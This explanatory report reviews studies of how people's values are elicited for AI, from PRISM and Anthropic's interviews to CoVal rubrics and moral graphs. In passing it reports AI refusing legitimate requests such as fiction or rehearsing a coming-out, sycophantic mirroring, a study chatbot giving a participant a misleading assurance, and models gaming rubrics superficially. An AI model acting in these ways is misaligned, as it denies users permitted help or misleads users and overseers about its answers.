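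Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and 10% had mixed feelings. Many supporters only wanted a warm, natural tone instead of a "robotic" one. Others wanted empathy or emotional support, including some who knew it would not be real. One wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the AI to keep its distance, and a few feared it might replace human relationships. The two groups may disagree less than they appear to, since an AI can be friendly without pretending to have feelings.

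Guardrails came up in 162 answers, of which 65% were in favour, 23% against and 11% mixed. Supporters wanted AI to avoid causing harm, and opponents complained of censorship and "watered down" answers. Some of those with mixed feelings had run into limits that didn't suit their situation. AI had flagged one person's fiction as harmful and refused to help another rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Several people suggested warnings that users could override.

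Support for guardrails is probably higher than their count suggests, because many similar requests were categorized as safety. Those requests asked AI not to help terrorists, encourage self-harm or show unsuitable material to children, and nobody asked for the opposite. This suggests that people disagree more about which refusals prevent harm than about whether AI should avoid it.

The 265 people who opposed influence had two main reasons. Some wanted to make up their own minds, and asked that AI "leave the decision to the human". Others objected to bias. One label covered both groups, so the 18% figure includes people who objected to bias rather than to persuasion. Participants also objected to opposite biases. One rejected a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another a "woke/liberal" one, so a developer who corrected the first bias could easily be accused of the second.

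### "Unless asked"

Many people attached conditions to their requests. One wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and another ruled out aggressive language "unless expressly requested". Some wanted an AI to behave differently with children. Others set rules without exceptions, for instance that an AI should never refuse to discuss a topic or never recommend anything illegal. The survey question encouraged conditions by asking how an AI should adapt to different settings, so people might add them less often without that prompt.

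Making an AI's behavior depend on the situation could settle some of the disagreements. For example, an AI that is businesslike by default and warm on request would suit most people on both sides of the disagreement over how human-like AI should be. It would not satisfy someone who fears that chatbots will replace friendships, because that person is worried about what other people will ask for.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that paired comparisons can't capture distinctions of this kind. That is true of any single comparison, because an annotator who picks the plainer of two replies doesn't record that she would have picked the warmer one if the user had asked for sympathy. But a reward model scores each reply together with the user's message, so it could learn when warmth is welcome from enough examples of both kinds of request. A written instruction can state this condition in one sentence.

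### What people hope AI will do for them

The PRISM instructions mostly describe an AI's manner and principles rather than what people hope to gain from it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports interviews about those hopes with 80,508 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages.

The interviews took place over one week in December 2025. A pop-up message invited people who had signed up for a personal account at least two weeks earlier (Anthropic, 2025, *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*). A version of Claude asked everyone a set list of questions, along with follow-up questions based on their answers. Each interview took about 10 to 15 minutes.

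One participant published the whole conversation in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The interviewer first asked what the participant had last used a chatbot for. It then asked what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with "anything in your life". Later it asked for an experience that felt like a step towards this vision, and whether AI might develop in ways that went against the vision or their values.

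Claude also classified the answers. It put each person's hopes into one main category but could record any number of concerns. According to the study's appendix, as quoted in the newsletter post *Compacting*, the researchers used an algorithm to group similar answers, derived the categories from these groups, and checked Claude's classifications by hand.

| Main hope | What people wanted | Share |
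|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | less routine work, more time for difficult or meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | personal growth, better mental or physical health, companionship | 13.7% |
| Life management | help with schedules, planning and mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | more time for family, friends, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | income and economic security | 9.7% |
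| Societal transformation | progress on disease, poverty, climate and similar problems | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | help to start and run a business | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | a patient teacher, new skills | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | help to make art, games, music or books | 5.6% |

The remaining 1% did not describe a hope. When the interviewer asked people whether AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes.

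The follow-up questions affected the results. Many people began by talking about productivity, and the interviewer then asked what being more productive would make possible. According to Anthropic, a wish to automate emails often turned out to be a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said AI had made her more efficient at work and had let her cook with her mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A questionnaire that stopped at the first answer would probably have found more people who wanted professional excellence and fewer who wanted more time.

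The participant who published the transcript wanted help with research, organising and planning. When the interviewer asked a similar question, about what this would free them to do, their answer was still about work. They wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony", in control of a project and responsible for its quality, with AI as a collaborator. It's hard to say which of the nine categories fits this best.

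The later answer may not be the real one either. Asking people what lies behind a wish prompts them to name something, and family is a respectable answer. The Colombian worker could enjoy being good at her job and also want to cook with her mother. Because Claude assigned each person one main hope, the table can't show both. Anthropic found that 50% of people discussed saving time as a benefit somewhere in the interview, while free time was the main hope for 11.1%.

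### What they worry about

People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% had none. The most common were:

- unreliability, such as invented facts and citations: 26.7%
- jobs and the economy: 22.3%
- loss of human autonomy: 21.9%
- loss of thinking skills through over-reliance on AI: 16.3%
- weak laws and oversight: 14.7%
- misinformation: 13.6%
- surveillance and loss of privacy: 13.1%
- malicious use, such as fraud and weapons: 13.0%

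Two of the top three concerns resemble what PRISM participants had written two years earlier. The concern about unreliability is similar to their request for truthfulness, and the concern about autonomy is similar to some participants' wish to make up their own minds. The disagreement about guardrails also reappears. About 12% complained that AI is too restricted, while 11% complained that it is sycophantic, meaning too agreeable and unwilling to push back. The studies used different samples, questions and coding, so the similarity is good evidence that these wishes are not a product of one method.

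People often feared the same thing they hoped for. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. One graduate student said they told Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and that it felt like an emotional affair. The order of the questions may have encouraged people to pair hopes with related fears, since the interviewer asked about their hopes and then about developments that would go against them. Anthropic replies that the question order would have produced similar links for every subject, but the link between hoping for economic gains and fearing job loss was much weaker.

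### Why a survey of Americans produced a different ranking

For *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over. The polling company YouGov recruited them from its online panel in November and December 2025. The answers were weighted to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Unlike the interviews, this survey included people who don't use AI.

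Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17. The most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%), and technological progress and making life easier (23% each). In the interviews, only 9.4% of people had a main hope that was about society, though healthcare was the most common subject of those hopes.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference. The interviewer asked about help with "anything in your life", which directs attention to personal problems, while the survey asked what people hoped AI would deliver and listed curing disease as a possible answer. An accountant whose father is ill could tell the interviewer that she wants to leave work early enough to visit him, and then choose curing disease on the survey. She would be counted under time freedom in one study and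 medical progress in the other without having changed her mind.

The number of choices also affects the percentages. If everyone in the survey picked three of the 17 hopes at random, each hope would get about 18%. In the interviews, each person counted towards only one of nine categories, so the average share was 11%. Curing disease is clearly popular in the survey, since 48% is far above 18%, but the gap between the two studies doesn't show that Americans are five times as interested in helping society as Claude users are.

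The survey and the interviews differed even more on fears. In the survey, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. In the interviews, the figures were 22%, 16% and 14%. The survey asked about 20 possible harms one by one and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". In the interviews, a worry counted only if the person brought it up.

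Differences between the samples explain part of the gap. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. In the interviews, only about 25% of North Americans mentioned jobs or the economy, less than half the figure for daily users in the survey. The daily users and the interviewees aren't identical groups, but the remaining gap is large enough to suggest that asking directly about each harm raised the survey's figures considerably.

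Unreliability may have been the most common concern in the interviews partly because regular users encounter AI's mistakes. Of those who discussed unreliability as a harm, 79% had seen it themselves. Fewer people mentioned concern about jobs and the economy, but it was the strongest predictor of people's overall opinion of AI.

Anthropic warns against comparing the survey's hopes with its fears. People could choose only three hopes but any number of fears, so the figures don't show that fear of job loss (64%) is more widespread than hope for cures (48%). *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic's later analysis of the interviews, adds that its measures depend on what people happened to mention, and recommends checking the findings with surveys that ask about each subject directly.

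The people Anthropic interviewed were also its own customers, who had found Claude useful enough to keep using it and chose to spend time talking about it. Anthropic wrote the questions, and Claude conducted the interviews, classified the answers and picked out quotations, which staff reviewed before publication. Participants knew they were talking to an AI about AI, which may have made some more polite and others more candid. Anthropic did publish unflattering results, including the survey's finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used. But while Anthropic released full transcripts for an earlier trial with 1,250 professionals, its report on the 80,508 interviews gives only percentages and selected quotations. By contrast, PRISM's answers are public, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could read and recode all of them.

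## Which values can be read from people's conversations with AI?

In ordinary conversations with a chatbot, people are trying to get something done and may mention what matters to them along the way, whereas people who answer a survey know that a researcher wants to hear about their values. Researchers have counted the values that appear in records of chatbot conversations, tried to predict individual people's values from these records, and estimated how often a request involves a conflict between two values.

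### What Claude's users said they valued

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude between 18 and 25 February 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read each conversation and gave it short labels, and the researchers saw only totals for labels that enough conversations shared.

The researchers first removed conversations in which values were unlikely to matter. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to rate each conversation on a four-level scale. Asking for the capital of France is level 1, because the answer is the same for everyone. Asking why Paris became the capital is level 2, planning a two-week trip to Italy is level 3, and asking "Should I change careers?" is level 4. They kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the original set.

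Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described each conversation's values in one to four words each, without a list to choose from. It found 2,483 different human values and 3,307 different AI values. The table shows the ten most common human values and how often Claude expressed the same ones. A dash means the value was not among Claude's ten most common.

| Value | Users | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% | 6.0% |
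| Efficiency | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| Clarity | 2.2% | 16.6% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% | 22.9% |
| Directness | 1.5% | – |
| Thoroughness | 1.5% | 14.3% |
| Clear communication | 1.4% | – |
| Accuracy | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Simplicity | 1.3% | – |
| Precision | 1.0% | – |

No human value was common, partly because similar values have separate labels. Clarity, clear communication, simplicity and directness could all mean the same thing. If no conversation had more than one of these labels, their combined share would be 6.4%, higher than authenticity's, though authenticity may also have near-synonyms further down the list. Huang and colleagues grouped the AI's values into broader categories but reported the human ones as separate labels.

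The tasks most often labeled "authenticity" were creating marketing content, writing fiction and preparing career materials. Someone who wants a cover letter to sound authentic is describing the letter rather than a goal for their own life. Most of the other values in the table are also qualities of good writing or good work. They are closer to what PRISM participants asked of an AI than to the values they named as their own.

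### Why more than half the conversations showed no human values

Claude found no human values in 54.9% of the conversations, mainly because it was instructed to record only what users stated directly about their beliefs, preferences or intentions. It had to ignore plain requests for facts or technical help, and any text that users shared but had not written.

Huang and colleagues chose this strict rule to respect users' privacy. In their example, someone is choosing between a resort and a modest campground for a family reunion. If she writes that she wants the reunion to strengthen family bonds, "family bonds" counts as a value. If she only alludes to the difference in cost, Claude should not infer that she wants poorer relatives to be able to come.

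The filter also kept many conversations that require judgement but have little to do with values, such as those about how to organise a computer program. In about 70% of the conversations about software development, Claude found no user values to respond to.

With a looser prompt, which covered values that users expressed or strongly implied, Claude found values in 64.3% of conversations, compared with 45.1% under the strict rule.

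For Claude's own values, the researchers counted both those it stated and those its answers implied. If a user complains that her job doesn't suit her and Claude suggests ways to reshape it, the label might be "personal agency", even if Claude never uses that phrase. Under this rule, only 1.4% of conversations were labeled as having no AI values.

The table's two columns are therefore not directly comparable. They don't show, for example, that Claude cares more about clarity than its users do. When the researchers counted only the values that Claude stated outright, intellectual honesty was among the most prominent, at 2.6%. That is close to the figures for users, which suggests that much of the gap between the columns comes from the counting rule.

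### How Claude responded

Claude supported users' values in about two-thirds of the conversations where it found any, stated or implied. Of all 308,210 conversations, it gave strong support in 28.2% and mild support in 14.5%. It reframed users' values in 6.6%, acknowledging a concern but offering another way to look at it. Reframing was most typical of conversations about relationships and mental health. Claude resisted users' values mildly in 2.4% and strongly in 3.0%, often when people wanted harmful or explicit material.

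Claude could respond to the same value in opposite ways. It was unusually likely both to strongly support "creative freedom" and to resist it, probably because some people used the phrase about a career and others about violent content.

Claude also mirrored users' values, expressing the same value as the user in about 20% of the conversations where it supported a user's value. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary of the study for general readers, acknowledges that the data don't show whether this is empathy or sycophancy. If the accountant asks for a direct comparison of two jobs and gets one, mirroring serves her well. To detect sycophancy, researchers would need to know whether agreeing with her made the advice worse.

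These results describe old models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 91% of the conversations, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus handled the rest. In a separate sample of conversations with Opus, 19.1% showed no user values, compared with 35.7% for 3.5 Sonnet. People often used Opus to write academic papers and fiction, so the difference probably comes from their tasks and not from how strongly they held their values.

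### Predicting one person's values

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Yun and colleagues could follow individual users and ask them whether the labels were right, but they had only 20 participants. Their chatbot, Day, ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed it to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. On average, participants had 8.5 chats and sent 159 messages over 24 days, on subjects from dinner plans to career worries. An AI model then used the chats to predict how each participant would answer Schwartz's 57 questions, and gave a reason for each answer.

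The AI's answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Two sets of random answers would match exactly 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time. Always guessing 5 might do better than random, because people tend to rate values highly. The correlation between the predicted and actual scores for the 19 values was about 0.58. The AI therefore predicted reasonably well which values ranked higher, but got many individual answers wrong.

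Agreement also varied widely between values. The AI's kappa was 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement, but only 0.15 for tradition and 0.08 for the security of society. It was 0.01 for independent thought, even though 75% of the AI's answers were within one point. This can happen when most people give similar answers, because the AI can come close without distinguishing between them. Participants' three answers about independent thought were also inconsistent, so there was no clear pattern to predict.

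Yun and colleagues suspect that the AI overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition because its training data had biased its estimates toward openness to change. The topics of the chats may also have contributed, since only 6% were about culture, while 23% were about other people.

The AI made some mistakes by treating people's silence on a topic as evidence that they didn't care much about it. One man rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but had never discussed it with Day. The AI rated it 2, explaining that he didn't think about it. After reading this, he said that "this one is really true". The AI also relied on irrelevant details, such as one participant's cheap kebab lunch, which it cited as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy.

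Participants then compared two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one from the AI, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers. The five who chose the AI's chart may have had good reasons, because questionnaires have errors too. One had misread some questions, and another thought she had stayed too close to the middle of the scale.

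### Why 13 participants were convinced

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that it can have them. Participants were often impressed by how the AI connected things they had said. One man had given a stable country a rating of 5, and the AI predicted that rating from his interest in strategy games, the risks of AI and law school. He called the prediction "a fair conclusion" from things he would have considered unrelated.

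The AI also imitated participants by answering questions they would ask a potential friend, such as what love means to them. Participants rated these answers 4.83 out of 6 for similarity to themselves, compared with 2.27 for answers the AI had written as their opposite.

This is better evidence that the AI was convincing than that it was accurate. The similarity ratings combined opinions with tone, so an answer that matched someone's way of writing could score well. On a question about wealth, answers based only on the questionnaire scored about as high as those based on a month of chats (4.85 and 4.80). A fluent explanation can also persuade someone even when it has little basis, as may have happened with the man who had never mentioned national security. Yun and colleagues suggest that such systems should show their uncertainty and give reasons for and against their conclusions.

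The participants were all in their twenties, and the researchers found them through personal and professional networks. Older people, or people who care more about tradition, might have been less impressed.

### How often do requests set values against each other?

The accountant's question about two jobs is hard because she wants both success and time with her parents. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) estimates how common such conflicts are. It uses WildChat, which *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes as a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024.

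Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled the opening messages of 10,000 English conversations. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify requests for personal advice and rate how relevant each of Schwartz's 19 values was to them. Only 92 messages asked for advice, and 23 of these (25%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 35%) contained a conflict.

A request counted as a conflict if at least two values from different regions of Schwartz's circle were central to it. The accountant's question would qualify, because achievement and benevolence are in opposite regions. But a request for an original way to protect a local forest could also qualify, even though the values it involves, self-direction and universalism, are in neighboring regions and so are compatible under Schwartz's theory. Some of the 23 requests may therefore not have been real conflicts.

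The study also missed conflicts that emerged later in a conversation or in other kinds of request, such as planning, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider their estimate conservative. It's unclear which error is larger. The confidence interval doesn't help, since it accounts for the small sample but not for mistakes in labelling.

If the estimate is roughly right, about one opening message in 435 asks for advice on a conflict between values. Any one user would rarely send such a request, but a service with 100 million new conversations a day would receive about 230,000 of these requests daily.

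### Fitting advice to a person's values

In their main experiment, Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested whether a model could adapt its advice to a person's values. They had AI models write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. They also used questionnaire answers from 959 people in the United States, from which they selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible.

For each request, the method multiplies how important each value is to the person, relative to her own average, by how relevant it is to the request (0, 0.5 or 1), and selects the two values with the highest products. Suppose the accountant's importance scores are 1.2 for caring for those close to her, 1.0 for personal security and 0.4 for achievement. If caring and achievement are fully relevant to her question and security is partly relevant, the products are 1.2 for caring, 0.5 for security and 0.4 for achievement.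 The method would then instruct the model to favour caring and security. It also names up to two relevant values that she rates below her own average, so that the model gives them less weight.

The researchers combined this instruction with two ways of changing the model itself. One was activation steering, in which they added a pattern associated with each selected value to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. The other was to train small add-ons to the model on pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair expressed the value more strongly.

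One AI model rated the values in each answer, and the researchers calculated the correlation between these ratings and the person's profile. A second model rated from 1 to 5 how well the answer's reasons supported its advice. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Information or method | Match with profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.13 | 4.0 |
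| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| Selected values and trained add-ons | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Giving the model demographic details barely changed the match, perhaps because they are poor guides to a person's values or because the model used them badly. Selecting a few values worked better than supplying all 19, including with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model. The match was worst for people who prioritized values such as power and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest this is because models learn to be cautious and considerate by default.

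Human readers noticed a much smaller difference. In a separate test, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The selected values averaged 4.62 when the model received the instruction and 4.44 when it did not. The researchers did not run this test on the two stronger methods.

The people who supplied the profiles never saw the advice, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have wanted it. The accountant might prefer a chatbot that questions her priorities to one that reinforces them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, which could help a company or campaign influence them.

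### What conversations cannot show

People can care deeply about something and never mention it to a chatbot, but a classifier can at least avoid treating that silence as indifference. The instructions in *Value Faces* (2026), which also rates Schwartz's values in conversations, assign −1 to a value that doesn't come up and reserve the lowest rating, 1, for values the person actively rejects. Under this rule, Yun and colleagues' AI should have left the question about national security blank, which would have prevented a mistake but still not shown the participant's view.

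A request also doesn't reveal the reason for it. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, sorted 1,193 logged conversations by what people asked for, not why. They point out that people can make the same request for very different reasons, and that it isn't always clear whether they are sincere. For example, a log of someone asking Claude to automate emails would probably show a desire for efficiency, but not the wish for family time that people often expressed in Anthropic's interviews.

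Many requests serve an employer or a customer. Huang and colleagues tried their prompts on a WildChat conversation in which someone wanted shorter product titles for a shopping website. Claude labelled the user's values as clarity, conciseness and efficiency. These may be what the shop needs, and the user may not care about them in personal writing.

Fiction and role-play cause a similar problem. Claude's instructions excluded text that users had not written themselves, but had no exception for invented characters. A novelist who asked for help with a speech they had written in defence of revenge could appear to value revenge. People may also appeal to creative freedom because they think it will get them around Claude's restrictions.

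The labels also depend on the classifier's assumptions. In another WildChat conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to prove that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and then to write something "trustworthy" about it. Claude recorded the values "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence". That may be correct, but the user could also have been a student writing an essay. Claude explained that the user "appears to hold strong religious convictions". This is an inference, although Claude was instructed to record only stated values.

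Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and accepted the labels for human values in 93.8% of cases. But they were judging labels Claude had already written, and the researchers didn't test how often the reviewers agreed with one another. *Whose Values?* criticises earlier work on detecting values for assuming that each text has one correct label. Two careful readers could disagree about the user who asked about currency trading, and nothing in the log would settle the disagreement.

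Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude, which did the labelling, may have been biased towards finding values from its own training, such as helpfulness. Claude summarised conversations in every language with short English labels, which may have hidden distinctions that matter to speakers of other languages.

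## How do researchers find the values behind a person's choice?

Suppose the accountant sees two replies from a chatbot, one that asks how often she hopes to see her parents and one that compares salaries, and she picks the first. She may have picked it because family comes first for her, because it was shorter, because it sounded kinder, or because the other reply got the rent wrong. The recorded choice and its effect on a reward model are the same in every case. A developer who wrongly assumes she chose it because of family could end up with a chatbot that asks every user about their parents.

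To find the reason for a choice, researchers have asked people to write criteria for a good answer and interviewed them about what they pay attention to when they choose. Others have asked people to vote on general rules for AI instead of choosing between answers.

### Criteria from the crowd

For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, researchers at OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI had already used the same study to compare public views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Each participant saw up to 20 requests to a chatbot, which the researchers had generated on subjects where the best answer depends partly on values. For each request, participants did the following:

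1. They ranked four answers, which a language model had written to represent different views of the ideal reply.
2. They rated six prepared criteria from −10 (an answer should avoid this) to +10 (an answer should do this).
3. If they wished, they added criteria of their own and rated those too.

Participants never saw one another's additions, so each added criterion has a single rating, from the person who wrote it.

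The researchers then used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" and an instruction to be neutral while also taking a side. This left 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. Each request has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer.

CoVal comes in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, an average of 15.4 per request, including ones that contradict each other. For the core version, a language model merged similar criteria and, with human review, chose up to four highly rated, compatible ones. The table shows the core rubric for a request asking whether universal basic income (UBI) would help the US economy, next to the full version's criteria that each item seems to combine.

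| Core version | Related criteria in the full version |
|---|---|
| Cite evidence from real trials and academic studies, including foreign ones | Use concrete data; say where UBI has been tried; use statistics from other countries |
| Give thorough pros and cons and let the user decide | Present arguments for and against; give thorough detail on both the positives and the negatives |
| Do not imply that poorer people are lazy | Do not hint that the less well-off are lazy |
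| Discuss effects on work, including how a basic level of UBI could preserve the incentive to work | Take seriously that UBI might discourage work; consider a UBI that prevents starvation but does not cover all living costs |

The core version is easier to use but loses some distinctions. For example, one criterion in the full version was that the AI should stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming. The core version requires neutrality without that exception. A single label would similarly lose the "unless asked" in many PRISM participants' instructions.

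Some conflicts also remain after the merging. In one request, a parent wanted help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". Under the core rubric, the AI should avoid expressing personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with the second criterion, but it is a moral position, and it may contradict the beliefs the parent wanted to explain. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

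### Turning criteria into a score

To score an answer with the full version, the researchers multiply the average rating of each criterion the answer meets by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. They add up the results and divide by the highest total any answer could reach.

Suppose the rubric for the accountant's question has three criteria:

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution |
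|---|---|---|---|
| Compares salaries and living costs | +6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Asks about her parents | +10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Tells her which job to take | −5 | 16 | −5 × 2 = −10 |

The best possible answer meets the first two criteria and avoids the third, scoring 22 points. An answer that only compares the jobs scores 12/22, or 0.55. One that also tells her which job to take scores 2/22, or 0.09.

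The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria with more raters. In this example, one enthusiastic person's criterion counts for almost as much as one that 16 people rated at +6. People probably add criteria they feel strongly about, so the score may overstate some unusual wishes. The core version's score is simply the share of its criteria that an answer meets.

Someone also has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion. In the example about the parent, the researchers judged that an answer from GPT-5-Chat affirmed same-sex relationships, although the answer left a blank where the family could fill in its own belief.

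The advantage of a rubric over a ranking is that people can see and dispute these judgements. The same GPT-5-Chat answer lost a point for not encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. A reader who thinks that criterion doesn't belong can remove it and recalculate the score.

Training models on rubrics can also reward the wrong behavior. An answer that meets every criterion in a full rubric would often be far too long, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model could learn to meet the criteria only superficially. *Rubrics Survey* (2026) lists this kind of gaming as an open problem.

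### Do the criteria predict people's choices?

The researchers tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests. They recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the first study. For each request, participants ranked three answers: the favourite from the first study, a version that a language model had rewritten to meet up to three more criteria, and a version that the model had rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

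When a participant preferred one answer to another, the preferred answer had the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings to get a single order for each request. The scores put about 75% of pairs in that order, and the two versions of CoVal did almost equally well.

The second figure is higher because some people disagree with the majority. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer to another. A score that ranks the popular answer higher matches the majority's preference but only 70% of individual choices, which is the most that any single score for everyone could match. If the score matches the majority on three-quarters of such pairs, it predicts 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%, or 60%, of individual choices.

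CoVal therefore predicts a group's preferred answer fairly well but the accountant's poorly. It did better when the gap between two scores was large, and was little better than chance when it was small.

### Interviews about what matters in a choice

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute argue that criteria and rules are often too vague, or too close to political slogans, to reveal what people care about. They define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, which is a practical matter, but wanting a place that suits an intimate conversation reflects something they value. This definition is narrower than Schwartz's because it ties a value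 to a particular kind of choice.

One method is called moral graph elicitation. Researchers tried it on 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

Participants chose one of three requests to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do homework. The third asked what weapons rioters had used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

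GPT-4 used the interview to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things for ChatGPT to pay attention to. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of genuine interest and opportunities to guide users towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes, and 97% ended up with a card. The software merged cards that appeared to express the same value, leaving 85 values.

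Two people who use the same word can end up with very different cards. By "honesty," one might mean watching for doubts about her own claims, while the other might mean noticing how a listener could misunderstand him.

### Which value is wiser?

In the second part of the process, participants compared values. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, such as a parent who first tries to instil discipline and then comes to believe that curiosity is a stronger motive. Participants read three stories and said whether each person had become wiser. The researchers used "wiser" to mean that the new value clarified what had been important about the old one or balanced it with other concerns.

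When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network, called the moral graph, has 85 values and 100 arrows. Each arrow applies only in a stated context, such as giving advice to someone in distress.

To find the leading values in each context, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that many other arrows point to. If people consider curiosity wiser than discipline and a third value wiser than curiosity, both judgements raise the third value's score.

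The researchers hoped this would bring out the views of people with relevant experience. They found 60 conversations with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This evidence is encouraging but limited. It concerns a single value, which appeared in about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%), and other participants may have favoured it for reasons unrelated to experience.

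Participants found the process acceptable. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair. But a patient interviewer could leave people satisfied with a card that misses something. Yun and colleagues' participants were also often impressed by an AI's account of their values, even though many of its predictions were wrong.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have approved of a persuasive story rather than of the value. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Researchers could test for it by giving another group an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction. If most of that group approved of moving from curiosity to discipline, the arrow from discipline to curiosity would be weak evidence that people consider curiosity wiser.

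Participants chose cards written for other requests about as often as cards written for the request they were considering (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But they also argue that values depend heavily on context, and if that were true of these cards, participants should have preferred the ones written for the request they were considering. The researchers selected cards related to each participant's own value, which may explain part of the result.

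### What one interview left out

The paper includes a full interview with a participant who began by saying that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The chatbot asked about a time when faith had guided a difficult decision. The participant described a pregnancy scare at college and admitted that they would have had an abortion, because they were frightened and thinking mainly of themselves. They had since become more religious and changed their mind. A survey about abortion would not have recorded this experience or the change of mind that followed.

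The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, but only for Christians, and said that encouraging a Muslim or Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users. That was misleading, because the purpose of the study was to combine participants' values into one guide for a model. When the participant objected again, the chatbot repeated its assurance. The participant then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot ended the interview.

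The final card leaves out the participant's objection to abortion and the restriction to Christians. Klingefjord and colleagues would call the objection an ideological statement and the card the value beneath it. They argue that many conflicts between values are illusory for this reason. That is probably right sometimes, but this participant may have cared about the rule itself, and a method that filters out rules will find less disagreement than there is.

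Interviewees also describe what they themselves would attend to, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may need different values, for example when it acts as a therapist. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer such a model's answers.

### Rules that the public wrote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that trained a model on principles written by the public. The project built on Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Developers then train on these choices much as they would on human ones. The list of principles is called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had written Claude's, and in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to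 write another.

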